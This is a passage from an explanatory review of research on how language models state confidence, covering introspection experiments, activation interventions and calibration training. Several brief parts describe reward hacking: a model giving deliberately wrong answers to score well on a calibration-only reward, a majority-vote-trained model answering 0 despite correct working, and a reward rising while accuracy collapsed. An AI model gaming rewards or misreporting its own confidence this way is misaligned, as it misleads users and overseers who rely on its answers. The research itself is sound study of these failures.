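Asking whether there is an unexpected thought helps with the last condition, because the injected concept doesn't itself make "yes" a more likely answer. Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and the other models did so less often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that the two Opus models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The models also embellished their reports with details that nobody could check.

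Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an intervention can make a model misreport its own intentions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional, though it still had not chosen it. The model's account of its intentions evidently drew on its earlier internal state, so the account was wrong when he altered that state.

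It isn't clear what the models detect in these experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated concept injection in open models and examined a simpler explanation. An injected pattern changes which words the model predicts, so the model may assign a low probability to the ordinary text of the conversation. It could then report that something was odd without representing its own thoughts.

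### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on confidence itself in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out whether a model works out its confidence while answering or when asked for it. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the later request.

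Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to the activations at the line break nevertheless raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same changes one token later had no effect. The layers where changes had the most effect were earlier at the line break than at the point where the model gives its rating, as one would expect if the model stores its confidence first and retrieves it later.

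Kumaran and colleagues then swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer, the confidence rating fell, even though the prompt was unchanged. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no such directional effect, so the change came from the confidence encoded in the swapped activations, not merely from the disruption.

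The researchers blocked connections within the network to trace how information reached the confidence rating. With a short prompt, blocking the connections from the question and answer to the rating position changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the connection from the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment rather than evaluate the answer again, though other routes may also contribute because only about 21% of ratings changed.

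The stored assessment contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional influences on the ratings may be biases.

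Confidence also seems to affect decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues shifted Gemma 3 27B's confidence from a low extreme to a high one, and the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. They derived the pattern used to shift confidence by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases where it didn't. The pattern may therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence, which would make its effect on abstention unsurprising.

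### A cause that isn't the chance of being right

A model's stated confidence can have a real internal cause and still be a poor guide to accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and trained two probes, one to predict from the activations how often the model would be right and the other to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate.

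Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, it was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have useful information about their accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without intervention. The strongest changes to its activations along a stated-confidence direction lowered this to 23% or raised it to 99%. The researchers made these changes while asking only for a confidence, not an answer, so the model's ability to solve the problems stayed the same.

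The two directions may be less separate than the figure of 0.04 suggests. One probe learned from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and the other from a prompt that asked only for a confidence. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by subtracting average activations, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt, a weak alignment. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The relationship between confidence and accuracy thus depends on how researchers ask for the confidence and how they measure the directions.

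The form of the statement matters too. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on short stories where logic determines whether certainty is justified. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The right response is that it might be in the blue box, or that it is if the story also rules out the red one.

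On questions the evidence left open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases. Some of these ratings may not be mistakes, because the prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer, and a model could be fully confident that the answer is unknown.

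The researchers then used a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, and picked the 20 that contributed most to expressions of uncertainty. Tripling their strength had very different effects on the three kinds of error:

| Form of the response | Overconfident errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "is" or "might" | 34 | 32 |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
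| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Suppressing the same features in correct, uncertain answers made the model express certainty every time. Suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model sounds certain by default and needs a specific signal to sound uncertain. That signal readily changed the model's wording but hardly affected its ratings. In the overconfident cases, the model already gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 95%. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would have concluded the model had no such signal. The study covers one small model with its reasoning turned off, so larger models or models that reason first may behave differently.

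### What an artificial state leaves open

Interventions can show that a model's stated confidence depends on its internal state, but not that the confidence is accurate or sensitive to small differences. Similarly, heating a thermometer's bulb with a lighter shows that the reading depends on the bulb's temperature, but not that the thermometer gives the right temperature for the room or can detect a change of half a degree. Mistral-7B's stated confidence can respond to a strong intervention and still not reflect the small natural differences between a date the model has learned well and one it has learned only partly.

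It is also hard to know what a pattern represents. Researchers usually find a confidence pattern by comparing cases where the model stated high and low confidence. Such a pattern could represent the model's assessment of its answer, or only a tendency to produce large numbers. Gemma's response to changes at the line break is evidence for an assessment, because the model has not yet been asked for a rating at that point. Finding that the same pattern changes several kinds of behaviour is also evidence for an assessment, as with the features that affected both Qwen3-4B's hedges and its use of "I don't know".

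An intervention can show that a statement has an internal cause while making the statement less faithful. Suppose the painter model answers 1961, a researcher then injects a low-confidence pattern, and the model's stated confidence falls from 90% to 30%. The drop shows that the injected state affected the statement. But without the injection, the model would still answer 1961 in six of ten new conversations, so its stated confidence has gone from 30 points above that rate to 30 points below it.

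Swapping activations between questions is closer to normal operation than adding a constructed pattern, because the model itself produced the swapped activations. Kumaran and colleagues also checked that their interventions changed activations by no more than the natural variation between questions. But a swap still combines the state from one answer with the text of another, which never happens when a user asks the model a question.

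## What happens when a proxy becomes the training target?

Changing a model's activations by hand alters its stated confidence only while the change is in place. A lasting change requires training the model toward a target. For the painter question, a developer could train the model to say 70%, its accuracy on similar questions, or 60%, how often its sampled answers agree. Each proxy has faults that the model can learn. Unlike testing, training can also change the model's answers.

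### Two early targets

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used a model's average accuracy on a type of question as the training target for its stated confidence. They sorted arithmetic questions into narrow types by operation, number of digits and format, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. They labelled all 100 answers, right or wrong, with GPT-3's accuracy on that type, then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on these examples.

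The confidence labels ignore differences between questions of the same type. Lin and colleagues point out that the answer 100 to 10 × 10 might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. In effect, the developer chooses a reference class, and training does not reward the model for expressing more confidence on questions that are easier than the rest of their class.

GPT-3 learned to state its confidence from addition and subtraction questions, where its median accuracy across question types was 21%. The researchers then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on these questions, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence did no better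 than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used each question's success rate as the training target. They sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The model learned to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right. In the painter example, six of the ten sampled answers were 1961 and three were 1964, so the target would be 60% if the right year was 1961 and 30% if it was 1964.

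A model with 52 billion parameters, trained on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where its predictions were uniformly too low. Adding LAMBADA and two other kinds of task to the training raised its LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. It also raised the AUROC on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, from 0.624 to 0.752.

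The share of right answers can overstate what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from Owain Evans, where the task is to name a composite number from 1 to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, so its label would be about 75% even if it didn't know what a composite number was.

### Rewarding right answers and honest percentages

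Both methods need labels before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages guessing and doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

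reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best report is q = p, which scores p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest report scores 0.49 on average for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and 0.01 for one with a 10% chance.

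Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer rewarded calibration alone, an honest report would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 for the 70% answer. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score in the full reward can cause the same problem. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

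Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
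| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its effect on discrimination is less clear. On the training task, the answer token probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for the stated confidences of the model trained with the new one. On the other sets, stated confidence did better, at 0.68 against 0.60. The calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers there often added up to more than 100%.

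Calibration may also improve mostly because a model learns the overall success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an AI agent on simulated household tasks in which 5.7% of steps counted as successes. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, which explains much of the improvement in calibration. But the agent also got somewhat better at distinguishing successful steps from unsuccessful ones. On early steps, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, and the success rate among the most confident tenth of steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

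Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidences that the model outputs. If a model outputs 95% in 99 out of 100 responses, a batch of eight responses to one question will contain another number only about 8% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidences start concentrated on a few values and stay that way throughout training. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidences equally.

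### What carries over to new questions and tasks

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, based their training labels on both agreement and accuracy. They sampled several answers to each question, measured what share matched the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 60% agreement were right 45% of the time, such an answer would be labeled with about 45% confidence.

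Training GPT-4.1-mini on these labels reduced its calibration error on new mathematics problems of the same kind from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains were smaller in subjects outside the training data. In a second task, the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The table gives the calibration error and then the AUROC of the model's stated percentages in new subjects.

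| Test questions | Before training | Trained on percentages | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.15, 0.66 |

Training on only one of the tasks didn't reliably help with the other. If both depended on a single internal sense of confidence, a model that learned to read that sense more accurately should have improved at both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines, and that training on both tasks made them overlap somewhat. Joint training also improved Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, but not its comparisons.

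### Training a model to report its own consistency

Agreement among a model's sampled answers can serve as a training target without an answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and compared every answer with the other nine. They added a hedge to each answer according to its level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. They kept all ten answers, including the rare ones, so that the model would learn to hedge without changing how often it gave each answer.

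Three models' scores on the faithfulness measure cMFG rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. A model that always used the same middling hedge would score about as well, at 0.75. But the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.78, used the whole range of hedges. Using them equally often but at random would score only about 0.63, so its hedges tracked how much its sampled answers agreed. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the question set.

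When a model trained this way gives widely varying answers to a question, each answer agrees with few of the others, so the model may write that it is "unlikely" that a certain person directed a film. A user who asked for the director's name might read this as a denial rather than a weak guess.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models state a confidence percentage for each sentence. The reward combined faithfulness with correctness, ordinary calibration and formatting. The model also had to predict what share of its percentages would be close to the agreement among its sampled responses.

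That prediction affects how strongly training reinforces a response. The researchers calculate Z = 1 − (F′ − F)², where F is the actual share and F′ is the predicted one. For a response that is more faithful than the average response to the same question, they multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If 80% of a response's percentages are approximately right, a prediction of 70% gives a multiplier of 1.99, while a prediction of 10% gives 1.51.

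They trained on 2,000 questions and tested on ten datasets, using a revised version of cMFG. With the multiplier, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for reinforcement learning without it. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with the multiplier but fell to 0.51 without it. The method of Eikema and colleagues gave 0.66 and 0.67, and GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt meant to encourage faithfulness. The multiplier also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, so the gain may not come entirely from practice at self-prediction.

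### Should the model say 20% or 95%?

Suppose a model repeats one answer in 95% of samples on each of a set of questions, and those answers are right 20% of the time. Training on outcomes rewards the model most for stating 20% confidence, while training for faithfulness rewards it most for stating 95%.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward with squared error | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
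| 57.5% | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| 95% | −0.52 | 1 |

In the middle row, a developer penalises the squared distance from both targets equally. The best report is then 57.5%, which a user would have no way to interpret because it is neither the chance of being right nor the chance of repeating the answer.

The conflict arises only if the model can recognise these questions. Suppose they make up a tenth of all questions with 95% agreement, and the model is right on 98% of the rest. If it can't tell the two groups apart, outcome training will teach it to report about 90% confidence on all of them, which is close to the faithful report.

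Some experiments suggest that improving one kind of calibration can worsen the other. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues applied three methods for matching confidence to accuracy to four models on four sets of questions. Without these methods, faithfulness scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. Scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17 with a method that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens, and to between 0.17 and 0.29 with a prompt asking the model to list facts and reflect on them. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single number, raised the score in eight of 16 cases and lowered it in five.

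Gaps in coverage partly explain the largest drops, as they do the other scores below 0.25. The experiment also didn't include fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a reward like the one from Damani and colleagues would make a model less faithful.

Metacognitive training gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the multiplier raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened the Brier score of the model's sampled agreement from 0.20 to 0.26. The Brier score was still better than the 0.33 before training.

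Outcome training is useful to someone who has to act on the answer. In the earlier example, where a search is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 20%, a model that reports 95% confidence would skip the search and usually be wrong. Faithfulness training helps someone who wants to know how settled the model's answer is, for example to predict whether it will contradict itself tomorrow. Eikema and colleagues treat these as separate goals. They want earlier training to make the model's beliefs accurate and their own method to make those beliefs visible, and they object that outcome training may replace the original beliefs with new knowledge about the task.

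### Labels that go out of date

A label describes the model that produced the samples, but training changes that model, so the label can become outdated. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox" and argue for it without testing it. If a model learns the painter's birth year during training while the answer in its training examples is still "I don't know", it learns to express doubt about something it now knows.

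*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measured a similar effect. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered most correctly and confidently raised its success rate on 69% of the questions where that rate had been below 50%. The model may still have answered many of these wrong most of the time, so not necessarily all of the old labels became false. But the study identifies the mismatch as a significant reason why models trained to decline questions decline too many.

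One remedy is to score the model's current answers, as Damani and colleagues do, so that the target changes as the model improves. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) instead trains a separate predictor of correctness, using the answers and scores that reinforcement learning already produces. The predictor is trained on them in the order the model produced the answers, so the last examples come from the latest version of the model.

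Fixed labels are less of a problem if training hardly changes the answers. Eikema and colleagues checked this by drawing 20 answers per question before and after fine-tuning. The two sets differed from each other only slightly more than two sets drawn from the original model did.

### Surface cues

A model can also meet a training target by learning which questions look hard. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn to hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name, regardless of what is in its memory. A model following this rule could pass a test on painters' birth years, but it would still hedge about obscure painters after it had learned their dates.

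Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's stated confidence reflected more than surface cues by building a simple statistical model that saw only the operation, the number of digits and the number format. On multiplication and division, the simple model had a Brier score of 0.177, compared with 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence (lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the simple model scored 0.297 and GPT-3 scored 0.290, so GPT-3 had almost no advantage. Even a clear advantage would show only that GPT-3 used something beyond these three cues.

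Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, the prediction rose to 78%. A prediction based only on the subject's rarity would not have changed. But hints with faulty reasoning partly fooled the model, so it was also responding to text that only looked helpful.

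Training on varied subjects makes a narrow cue less useful, which may explain some of the gains from adding tasks. Yona and colleagues recommend looking for the remaining cues with tests such as concept injection, which are already used to look for privileged access.

### Making the samples agree

A model can match its stated confidence to its sampled agreement by changing either the confidence or the answers. If it answered "1961" to every question about a birth year and claimed to be certain each time, it would be perfectly faithful by this measure.

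The best evidence that training can push models in this direction comes from majority-vote rewards, which developers use to improve reasoning without an answer key. The model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this drives the probability of the most common answer towards 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

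In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model rewarded for agreement among its samples learned to give the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It got the full reward because all its samples agreed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version on competition mathematics, where agreement rose much faster than in training on the true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

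Majority-vote training can sometimes work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues for judging it by its effect across many questions, because learning from one question can improve answers to others. In its experiments, the majority answer on new problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as resampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still produced higher accuracy, and majority-vote training mainly made single answers match the majority more often. That can help a user who asks once, but it leaves less variation between answers from which to measure uncertainty.

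Developers have several ways to prevent a collapse:

- **Reward variety.** *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) added a bonus for varied answers to majority-vote training on multiple-choice questions. In one set of runs, every run collapsed with a bonus 20% below the predicted threshold, and none did with a bonus about 20% above it. But sampled agreement then depends partly on the size of the bonus.
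- **Include some true answers.** In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluator model approved its solutions. After long training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying the evaluator with the true answers to 1% or 10% of the questions prevented this.
- **Measure agreement before training.** The model can't then raise its score by changing its answers, as in the method of Eikema and colleagues. But the labels will go out of date if the answers change anyway.

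The metacognitive training of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues measures agreement during training and also rewards correctness. Both main models became more accurate, which is evidence that they did not collapse onto arbitrary answers, though they could still have become more consistent in their remaining mistakes.

### Blind spots in the target

Even if training works as intended, the model can only learn what the target contains. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If all ten samples give the same wrong year, the training example will describe that year as "certain".

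Steyvers and colleagues convert agreement to accuracy, which corrects the labels on average but can't separate facts the model remembers from myths it repeats. If answers with full agreement are right 80% of the time, every such answer gets a label of about 80%. Their results on questions about common misconceptions show this problem. After training on the comparison task, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question with higher sampled agreement in 68% of pairs, but when it answered only one question in a pair correctly, it picked that one just 56% of the time. On medical questions, the figures were 75% and 80%.

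Rewards based on correct answers avoid this fault but depend on the answer key. If the key contains a popular error about a painter, the model will learn to state that error with confidence. Correcting the key fixes the problem for the questions it covers. For questions without a key, developers have to hope that what the model learned elsewhere carries over. This transfer can be incomplete, as shown by the calibration error of 0.21 that Damani and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions.
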